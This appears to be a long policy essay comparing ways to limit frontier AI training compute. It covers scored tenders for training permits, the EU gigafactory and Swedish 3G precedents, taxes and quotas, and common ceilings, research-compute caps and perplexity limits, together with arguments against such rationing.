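In a public tender, the authority publishes its criteria, scores each application against them, and writes each winner's promises into a contract. One developer might promise to keep its model's parameters on machines that could withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service, and another to give outside testers two months with the model before release. A tender gives developers a reason to offer more than a statute would require, because a statute has to set the same requirements for everyone and so tends to require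 what most developers can already do.

### From call to contract

The authority would begin with a call for tenders that sets out the number of permits, the period they cover, the criteria and their weights, and a draft contract. Publishing the criteria's weights in advance makes it harder for officials to adjust them later for a favoured firm. Developers can also see which improvements are worth paying for.

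Developers must next meet minimum qualifications, which are pass-or-fail. For a training quota, these might be enough money and chips to finish the run, a recent security audit, and no unresolved serious incidents. Assessors then score the remaining bids. Like the evaluators who would set a risk multiplier, they would have to do this before there is a model to test.

The authority ranks the bids and awards quotas in that order until it reaches the cap. Losing bidders can go to court, which would normally check whether the authority followed its own rules, without rescoring the bids. A short pause before anyone signs would give losing bidders time to file a challenge.

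The contract would divide the training run into milestones. With a quota of ten permits, the authority might release three after a security inspection, four after evaluators had tested the partly trained model, and the last three after further tests. Instalments matter because developers use up a training quota quickly. If the developer breaks its promises, the authority can withdraw unused permits and offer them to the next developer on the list, but it can't undo 5 × 10^26 FLOP of completed training.

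### How weights decide the winner

Suppose developers X and Y want the same ten permits. X offers more money, while Y has better safety plans and would do more for the public.

| Bidder | Price | Safety | Public benefit | Total with weights 40/40/20 | Total with weights 60/25/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 50 | 74 | 82.5 |
| Y | 70 | 90 | 70 | 78 | 75 |

If price counts for 40%, safety for 40% and public benefit for 20%, Y wins by 78 to 74. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the same bids put X ahead by 82.5 to 75. If safety keeps twice the weight of public benefit, X overtakes Y once price counts for more than about 47%. The choice of weights is therefore the main policy decision, and a legislature delegates it if it lets officials set them.

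The weights also determine how much money a point of safety is worth. If X bids $150 million a permit and Y bids $105 million, and price is scored in proportion to the highest bid, X scores 100 and Y scores 70. Each point of price is then worth $1.5 million a permit, or $15 million for all ten. A point of safety is worth the same under the first set of weights. Under the second set, it is worth $6.25 million.

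When each price is scored against the highest bid, a new bidder can change how the other bidders rank against each other. Suppose the authority uses the second set of weights and has two lots of ten permits, and a third developer, Z, bids $300 million a permit. Z wins the first lot on price alone. The price scores of X and Y fall to 50 and 35, and Y wins the second lot by 54 points to 52.5. Without Z, X would have finished ahead of Y. A fixed scale, such as one point for every $1.5 million a permit, avoids this.

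The economist Yeon-Koo Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality and a published rule turns the two into one score. Adapted to a quota, for which the developer pays the government, a simple rule of this kind is:

score = payment + s(q)

Here q is the developer's level of safety, s(q) is the dollar value the rule assigns to that level, and c(q) is the developer's cost of reaching it. To reach any given score, the developer spends least by choosing the q that maximizes s(q) − c(q), and it then competes only through the payment.

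Suppose that achieving a safety score of q costs a developer $0.1 million × q². The last point costs about $0.2 million × q. If each point is worth $15 million under the scoring rule, the developer stops at 75, and if each is worth $6.25 million, it stops at about 31. The weights therefore affect how safe the winner is as well as who wins.

Che also found that a buyer does best by rewarding quality somewhat less than it values it, provided that it can commit to the rule. This reduces the advantage of firms that can supply quality cheaply, so they have to offer a better price. The approach suits a buyer who wants to save money, but an authority that cares far more about safety than revenue has little reason to adopt it.

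### How governments award scarce compute

The EU is using a tender to choose who will build its AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, opened the call in July 2026. The call can support up to seven projects, and 18 member states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Private investors are to provide most of the money, and the EU and the member states will buy computing time in the finished centres.

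Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a bidder needs an average yearly turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. Assessors first score technical quality (40%), potential impact (20%) and financial feasibility (40%). They reject any bid with fewer than 60 points out of 100, or with too few on any single item. EuroHPC JU ranks the rest by a second formula:

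final score = 0.5 × first score + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

Price therefore counts for a quarter of the final score, and the formula measures each price against the lowest one offered, with the side effect described above. The technical item covering service quality, cybersecurity and trustworthiness is worth at most 15 technical points out of 100, or 3% of the final score. The item for European added value, including strategic autonomy, is worth 6%. Bidders can't neglect security, because they need 9 of those 15 points to stay in the competition and other items also cover security. But these weights come from a programme for building capacity, and a legislature that copied them for training quotas would mostly select for scale, finance and price.

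The contracts have milestones that anyone can check. Agence Europe reported that each gigafactory must start operating within 18 months of signing, and that the smaller ones must install at least 25,000 advanced processors at first and 75,000 in the second phase.

Britain awards time on its public supercomputers through the AI Research Resource. Startups can receive up to 1 million GPU hours each (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The government's Sovereign AI unit lists four criteria in *Offer Beyond Investment*: strategic relevance to the UK, a plan for growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. Safety is not a criterion, though applicants must pass due diligence. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three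 months. It also announces twice as much compute for the startups the unit supports.

These amounts are small by frontier standards. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, and at that speed 1 million GPU hours is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of California's threshold. All the applications together would total about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for two runs just above the threshold.

Both programmes give access to machines, or public money to build them, but not a right to train, so an applicant that loses can still train whatever it likes on chips rented elsewhere. A developer that lost a tender for training quotas would have to abandon or shrink its run, so it would have much more reason to lobby beforehand and sue afterwards. A closer precedent is a contest for something a firm legally needs in order to operate.

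### Sweden's 3G licences

In 2000, while Britain was auctioning its 3G spectrum, Sweden gave away four licences on merit in what the industry calls a beauty contest. The regulator, PTS, believed that Swedish law ruled out an auction, and it also wanted fast construction and national coverage (Hultén, Andersson and Valiente, *3G Mobile Policy*).

Ten applicants each paid a fee of about $10,000. PTS first checked their finances, technology, business plans and expertise, and five failed, including Telia, the former state monopoly, which had 51% of Swedish mobile subscriptions. Telia planned 4,100 base stations at a cost of 6.8 billion kronor. PTS concluded that its network would be too slow in much of the country for the services in its own business plan. Another applicant, HI3G, proposed 20,184 base stations for 36.9 billion kronor.

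PTS then gave the five survivors points for the area and population they promised to cover and how soon. Europolitan, HI3G, Orange and Tele2 each promised to reach nearly 100% of the population by the end of 2003, and got the maximum score and a licence. Telenordia promised 98% and did not get a licence. Hultén and his co-authors point out that if a fifth applicant had also scored the maximum, the method offered no obvious way to choose between them.

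The promises became licence conditions, which PTS could enforce with fines and, in some circumstances, by revoking the licence. Three of the losers went to court. PTS had issued the four licences in a single decision, so a successful appeal could have cancelled them all. The court upheld the decision in June 2001, although it called the way PTS had compared coverage maps "unscientific".

None of the companies could build as fast as it had promised, according to a company history by Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. The networks were working by the January 2002 deadline, but they reached only a few blocks around each head office, and only selected employees could use them. Europolitan, by then part of Vodafone, asked to move the 2003 deadline to the end of 2005 because it was struggling to get building permits for masts. The Independent reported in *Sweden rejects 3G delay for Vodafone*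 that PTS refused.

Orange gave up on 3G in Sweden. It agreed to sell its licence to a joint company of Tele2 and Telia's successor, according to RCR Wireless News' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004). Telia had lost the contest but within weeks gained access to 3G through a partnership with one of the winners. In 2023 PTS auctioned licences in several bands, including one used for 3G, for 4.23 billion kronor. Its director-general said he was satisfied with the method in PTS's *The auction in the 900 MHz, 2.1 GHz and 2.6 GHz bands*.

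### Promises, discretion and delay

PTS had designed its points so that applicants could work out their own scores. This left officials little room for favouritism in the second round, but applicants also knew exactly what to promise. An authority could instead use vaguer criteria and rely on expert judgement. Applicants would then find it harder to win by promising a bold number, but the decision would be easier to influence, and tenders can't fully avoid this trade-off.

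The promises in a training tender would also be harder to check than Sweden's. PTS could define coverage as a certain signal strength 1.7 metres above the ground. Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring auctions do better than bargaining and often come close to the best possible procedure, but their model assumes that a contract can specify quality. Their example is highway repair, where an authority can count the days a job takes. A promise such as "We will respond responsibly to warning signs" has no such measure. A careful authority would give points only for commitments that an inspector could confirm, such as how many weeks outside testers get with the model. Bidders would then offer more of these commitments, which may not be the most important ones.

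Performance bonds can make promises more expensive to break. The developer deposits a sum that the authority keeps if it finds a breach. Suppose a developer would save $100 million by skipping a security measure and has a one in four chance of being caught. The bond would have to exceed $400 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving.

The threat of withdrawal is more believable for training quotas than it was for 3G licences. Revoking a Swedish licence would have left the country with fewer networks when the government wanted more. An authority that wants less training loses little by cancelling permits the developer hasn't used yet.

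Lobbying is harder to contain, because small differences in judgement would be worth a lot of money. With the 40/40/20 weights above, Y's lead disappears if assessors give its safety plan 80 points instead of 90. In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total that all of them spend on winning. Under this model, five equal rivals for a free quota worth $1 billion would spend $800 million between them. Some of that might pay for real safety work, but much of it would pay for consultants. Charging for the quota would reduce this spending. If the winner had to pay $700 million, the quota would be worth only $300 million more than its price, and the model's total would fall to $240 million.

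Independent assessors also help limit political influence if they make the final decision. In the gigafactory tender, five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts advise an evaluation committee. The executive director may then suggest changes to the ranking, and a governing board makes the final selection. A project also can't win without money from its host country, however high its score. Political influence is therefore still possible at several points, even with published weights and outside experts.

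Tenders are also slow. The EU had expected to choose its gigafactories by the end of 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that it had anticipated four or five candidates and received 77 proposals. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for the larger centres and to February 2027 for the smaller ones, then gave the larger ones until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable". A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that plans to bid, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional.

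Much of this delay came from governments arranging their share of the money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives national budget procedures as the reason for the February date, and a training quota would need no such funding. Sweden had no subsidies to arrange, but still took seven months from invitation to award and another six to get through the court. On that timetable, if demand for training compute grew fourfold a year, it would more than double before the award and more than quadruple before the ruling. An authority could save time by keeping a standing list of qualified developers and running a short contest each year.

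### A safety test followed by an auction

The authority could also split the decision in two. Officials would first decide which developers are safe enough to take part, which amounts to licensing them. An auction would then divide the permits among those developers, so officials would no longer have to score acceptable developers against each other.

Whoever runs the auction would still have to set the pass mark. If it is 55 points for safety, developers X and Y both enter the auction and X wins on price. If it is 70, only Y qualifies and, with no rival bidder, pays the reserve price. A developer that has passed also gains nothing from further safety work, whereas under a scoring rule each additional point improves its bid.

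*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) gives one reason to prefer scoring: it showed that scoring auctions outperform both beauty contests and price-only auctions with minimum quality thresholds. But that result depends on the buyer being able to specify and confirm quality. Assessors can probably agree on whether a developer keeps its model on isolated machines, but they are much less likely to agree on whether its test plan deserves 78 points or 83. While measurement is this crude, a demanding pass mark followed by an auction seems better, perhaps with extra points for the few commitments that an inspector can count.

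The safety test would also shrink a field that is already small. A cap that is tight for five developers may be loose for the three that pass, so the authority would do better to decide how many permits to offer after the safety test.

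## The case for a tax or a common ceiling instead of quotas

An authority that sells or awards quotas must first set a cap without knowing what training is worth to developers. Some critics would instead tax each unit of training and let developers decide how much to do. Others object that a quota lets a few developers do what the law forbids everyone else to do. They want a common ceiling that nobody can pay to exceed.

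### A tax on training

Sammet and Wale worked out a training tax at a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum when GPT-4 was new. Their formula takes the number of parameters in the model, the amount of training data, and the type of data. In the linear version, which they prefer, the tax before any exemption is:

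tax = k × parameters × bytes of new training data

The rate k depends on the type of data and would be lower for images than for text because images take up more bytes. A threshold exempts small models and small datasets. A developer who continues to train an existing model pays tax only on the data it adds, so splitting the data into portions doesn't reduce the total.

One illustrative rate sets k at about 1.3 × 10^-16 dollars, so a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, an estimated 200 times the cost of training it. At the same rate, a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would owe very little.

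Since training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, this tax is close to a tax on compute. At four bytes a token, the tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about $8.5 billion, roughly 120 times the cost of the computing. The two measures diverge in reinforcement learning, where developers can use a great deal of compute on a small set of problems. Developers would also dispute which data count. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 says its web text was 45 terabytes before filtering and 570 gigabytes afterwards. If only the filtered text counted, the tax on GPT-3 would fall from $1 billion to about $13 million.

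Sammet and Wale considered a formula that rises steeply past a certain model size, which would spare smaller models almost entirely. But the authority would then have to know what size is dangerous. If the fee were $1 trillion at the size that experts think AGI needs, and an advance then halved that size, a linear fee would still be $500 billion, while a steep one might shrink by a factor of a million.

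A commenter on the forum objected that carbon taxes make sense because a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one. The harm from AI may not add up this way, since the first company to train a new generation of models could create most of the danger by itself.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge of perhaps 10% of the price on the tokens that a finished model processes for its final customers. They want it to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over paid work, and to let countries that use AI collect some of the money even if the models run elsewhere. A token tax would discourage innovation less than a tax on FLOP, which they consider an advantage but which is a drawback for a legislature that wants to slow training.

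### When a tax does better than a quota

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and quotas in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a regulator knew every firm's costs, it could get the same result from either. The choice matters when it is unsure of those costs and can't quickly correct a mistake. Under a quota, the mistake changes what firms pay, while under a tax it changes how much they train. When marginal costs and benefits follow straight lines, the expected advantage of the tax is:

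Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

- c is the slope of marginal cost: how much more it costs developers to give up each further unit of compute than the one before.
- b is the slope of marginal benefit: how much less harm each further cut prevents than the one before.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost.

If c is larger than b, the tax does better. If b is larger, the quota does.

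Suppose developers would use 30 units of 10^26 FLOP for training without a limit, and the authority wants them to cut 10. It expects the first unit they give up to cost them $10 million, the second $20 million, and so on up to $100 million for the tenth. It can therefore either issue 20 permits or tax compute at $100 million a unit. But its estimate of the cost is $40 million a unit too low or too high, with equal probability, so the variance of its error, σ², is 1,600. Developers cut 10 units under the quota in either case. Under the tax, they cut 6 if cutting costs more than expected and 14 if it costs less.

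| | Gradual harm (b = 2) | Sharply rising danger (b = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut if costs are high / low | 6.7 / 13.3 | 9 / 11 |
| Cut under the quota | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Cut under the tax | 6 / 14 | 6 / 14 |
| Expected advantage of the tax | $64 million | −$160 million |

If harm grows gradually with compute, the best cut in compute depends mostly on what the cut costs, and a tax will produce roughly that cut. A quota is safer if danger rises sharply past some scale, because exceeding that scale even slightly does great harm.

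*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the same forum, divides AI's risks along these lines. It proposes a hard cap on all the compute a developer uses for research and development (R&D), a progressive tax below the cap, and a maximum for any single training run to guard against evasion. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse or an AI with goals its developers didn't intend. The tax is for harms that grow with capability and that society needs time to adapt to.

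The argument for a quota weakens if nobody knows where the sharp rise begins. In a simple example, a catastrophe happens once total training reaches some point between 0 and 100 units, with every point equally likely. Each extra unit then adds the same one percentage point of risk, so b is zero and the formula favours a tax. But if the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the correct tax would be $100 billion per unit. No bidder in the earlier auction example valued a unit at more than $250 million, so a tax that high would in effect ban training.

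Weitzman's formula also assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about harm. In AI the two are probably correlated, because holding back will cost developers most when new models turn out to be unusually powerful. Suppose that whenever giving up a unit costs $40 million more than expected, it also prevents $40 million more harm, and whenever it costs $40 million less, it prevents $40 million less. With b = 2, the best cut is now 10 units in both cases. The quota produces exactly that cut, while the tax does $96 million worse on average. This correlation seems a better reason to prefer a quota than the sharp rise in danger, because it doesn't depend on knowing where the rise begins.

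An authority can also combine the two, as the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976). It issues a fixed number of permits, but sells extra ones if the price reaches a ceiling and withholds some if the price falls to a floor. In the example, 20 permits would trade at $140 million if costs are high and $60 million if they are low. With a ceiling of $120 million and a floor of $80 million, the authority sells two extra permits if costs are high, and developers cut 8 units. If costs are low, it withholds two permits, and developers cut 12 units.

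If harm rises gradually, the mixed design does about $11 million worse on average than the best cut, compared with $67 million for the plain quota and $3 million for the tax. If danger rises sharply, the mixed design and the quota each do $20 million worse, while the tax does $180 million worse. These particular numbers favor the mixed design, but it usually avoids the worst mistakes of both the quota and the tax.

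California's carbon market has a price floor and ceiling of this kind. If the danger is catastrophic, the price ceiling is the weak point, because developers could exceed the cap by any amount as long as they paid. The authority could limit the number of extra permits, as the carbon market of the north-eastern American states does, but the price could then rise past the ceiling once those permits ran out.

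### A ceiling that nobody can pay to exceed

People who want a common ceiling don't think a payment makes an extreme risk acceptable. The money would go to one government, while a catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in the sale. A tax or an auction also lets the richest developer take the largest risk. But a common ceiling stops careful and careless developers at the same point, so it doesn't reward safety as a tender or a risk multiplier can.

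In 2023 a post on LessWrong proposed a rule with two thresholds. Above the "Frontier" threshold, government inspectors would test the model at several points during training and could pause the run at any time. Above the "Horizon" threshold, the rule would forbid the run unless a supermajority of an expert board and every government in the agreement approved it. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause, and the board could lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. The rule would also count compute more broadly than California does now, by including in each run's total the operations used for the model it started from and for any models that had generated its training data, back to September 2021.

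In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes that nobody be allowed to use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model, or to run one at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. A training quota doesn't limit running speed, although a developer can get faster and often better work from a finished model by using more chips. About 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed would reach 10^20 FLOP/s, and they would need almost four months to perform 10^27 operations.

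Aguirre's training limit is ten times California's threshold, but the largest runs would reach that limit by about the end of 2026 if they kept growing fourfold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, proposes a much lower ceiling. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. That ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so developers could no longer train models as large as many they already sell. Governments would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a smaller hidden cluster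 would take longer. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence for as long as necessary, but *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns against an absolute pause, because nobody can predict when extra time will be most useful. A pause that comes too early uses up time when safety researchers have little information to work with, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The essay argues instead for a cap that rises at an adjustable rate, or a tax whose rate the authority can change.

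### Limiting the share of compute that goes to research

In August 2026, several members of the AI Futures Project proposed limits that would also cover the experiments a ceiling on training runs leaves out. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes an option that would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide which projects were really about safety, because a company has little reason to improve its models in full view of its competitors, and outsiders could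 spot the worst violations. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimum shares. In an emergency, it could raise the customers' share to 100%, which would stop training altogether.

By November the proposal had become a limit on the compute used for capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) include in this category experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the AI agents that help with either. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. The company would shift most of the 64% to customers and safety work, and an independent auditor would verify its figures.

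They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they advocate the policy and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They reason that any policy that slows AI must either reduce an input to its development, such as compute for training and experiments or the labour of people and AI agents, or make developers use those inputs less efficiently. A cap on capabilities compute reduces several inputs at once, because AI agents also need compute.

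A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute divides the compute it gets by 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning projected for AI as a whole, the 15% share would match the original amount after about a year. Research would then continue about a year behind schedule, with its compute growing as fast as before.

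But progress doesn't slow in exact proportion to compute. A LessWrong post estimates that with a tenth of the compute, takeoff (an intelligence explosion) would be about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking control. They would use the year to put in place something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

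AI Futures expects much less from delaying individual training runs. Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but it continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. If the estimate is roughly right, a quota that covers only large training runs would gain very little time.

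Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legislation to pace AI. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two of the AI Futures authors, rates research caps as good as such waiting periods or slightly better, and says that using both would be ideal. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, as AI does more of the research.

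Instead of capping compute, Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set those levels. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would also start from thresholds, but for how far AI has automated AI research. Above them, the government would give companies incentives, such as a tax on capabilities compute, to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing AI development would do more good than harm, and recommend only preparing for it.

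### A limit on how well models predict

A ceiling based on capability needs a measure of capability that developers can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. After pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

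log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91; lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

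He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on a milestone they must reach before anyone passes it, such as developing a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He hasn't set the first limit, and Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

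Unlike a limit on compute, a limit based on perplexity doesn't loosen as pre-training becomes more efficient, because perplexity falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. Perplexity also suits a common ceiling better than a quota, since an authority can't divide a score of 0.70 among five companies the way it can divide 10^27 FLOP.

Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across developers, who use different data, and that perplexity misses improvements made after pre-training. Those improvements can be very large. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a review of the proposal, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

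In AI Futures' 2 December reply, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing AI.

They worry that developers could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new training objective or way of splitting text into tokens was meant to cheat. They also find it plausible that further training of existing base models could produce an AI researcher better than any human, which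 could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

Another concern is that developers would keep improving algorithms they weren't yet allowed to use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could quickly catch up, and in the meantime competitors could steal the algorithms. Larsen and colleagues admit that their own proposal has a similar problem, because a company could move its chips back to capabilities research. But they argue that a later spurt in capabilities makes a limit harmful only if it outweighs the time already gained. They would support a perplexity limit much more strongly if it also restricted progress in pre-training algorithms.

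## The case against rationing training compute

People who favour a tax or a common ceiling agree with quota advocates that the law should limit training. Other critics disagree. Some would use compute thresholds only to decide which models to examine, others doubt that thresholds are useful even for that, and the most determined oppose slowing AI at all.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to identify models for scrutiny. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. They would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and adds that regulators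 need a way to update it.

This argument counts against a quota because mistakes are more expensive when compute is rationed than when it is used as a filter to decide which models to evaluate. Some models that take a lot of compute to train are harmless. With a filter, the developer of such a model pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but with a quota it has to buy permits or abandon the run. At the illustrative price of $150 million for 10^26 FLOP, permits for a harmless run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.2 billion. The authority couldn't easily correct this by returning the permits after testing the model, because total training would exceed the cap if developers used them again.

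A quota also makes the threshold harder to update. Raising a notification threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP spares some developers paperwork. If a regulator made the same change under a quota, a developer that had bought permits for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer need them.

A licence fits the filter argument much better, because it excludes only developers that fail its conditions. Quota advocates answer that licensing doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose each licensed run has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5% with five runs and 55% with 80, which is roughly the number of models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

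A quota that allowed only 40 of the 80 runs would lower the total risk to 33%. But if licence conditions cut the risk of each run from 1% to 0.1%, all 80 could go ahead with a total risk of 8%. Licensing is therefore the better instrument if officials can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which nobody can do reliably today. The calculation may also overstate the quota's benefit, because it assumes that the risks are independent. If most of the danger comes from the single most capable model, halving the number of runs reduces the total risk only slightly.

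A licence would be less useful than a quota to a legislature that wants to delay more capable AI. It would slow developers only while they worked to meet its conditions, and it might barely delay a well-prepared developer.

### Doubts about the threshold itself

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. A threshold can be crude if it only selects models for further evaluation. This defense doesn't apply to a quota, which uses the same crude measure to limit how much a developer may train.

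Part of Hooker's warning soon came true. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Within months a newer small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 at both. Such models also improve when they use more compute to answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

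The American states that have since adopted the 10^26 figure use it only as a trigger, and a rough filter may be good enough for that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions about how to count training compute, which would become expensive under a quota. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version. If a developer loses 10^26 FLOP this way, lawmakers would have to decide whether it needs another permit, and the developer would certainly object to paying another $150 million. If future models keep learning while they serve customers, all the compute used to serve them might count as training. If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor needs a permit too. States could answer each question differently, so the same run might need permits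 in one state and not in another.

The proposed alternative is to regulate any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development, or on compute. Annual spending would replace the amount of compute used to train a model as the trigger, though some rules could still apply to particular models. Regulators would look at all of the developer's activities, including how it protects its algorithms and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff. The American state laws partly follow this approach by placing heavier duties on large developers.

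Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the rules should be, so a quota is compatible with their trigger. An authority could give each large developer a yearly allowance for all its research compute, including compute used for failed runs and synthetic data. The authority would no longer need to decide where one training run ends and another begins, but it would still have to distinguish research compute from compute used to serve customers. A small company with an unusually efficient method could also escape the rules.

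Quota advocates can fairly say that a rough limit may be better than none, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves note that the law uses proxies all the time. But a proxy becomes less reliable when people have a reason to work around it, and having to pay for a permit gives them a much stronger reason than having to report does.

### Opposition to slowing AI

President Trump objects that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. At an event with technology executives in September 2026, he said that the race would have a winner and a loser and that he wanted America to stay ahead (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). His administration has also tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that he wrote after the November elections that he was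 "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". His objection would apply directly to a quota that bound only American developers. Advocates of such a quota would have to show either that the American lead is large enough to give some of it up or that China would accept a similar limit.

Others don't believe that AI powerful enough to justify a slowdown is coming soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls this the strongest objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown. He quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and finds the plan implausible from the start. Thezvi believes superintelligence probably is coming soon, but says that anyone who disagrees should oppose the plan.

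Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and once worked for the British government, makes a broader case. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his nine objections at length. He thinks societies should rely on trial and error, with special precautions only for a narrow set of risks such as biological ones. He thinks a detailed plan for the whole economy resembles central planning, in which a small elite caps compute and creates "state-administered scarcity rents", profits that exist only because the state restricts supply. He also fears what governments would do with the power to monitor data centres and shut down most training, because states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have.

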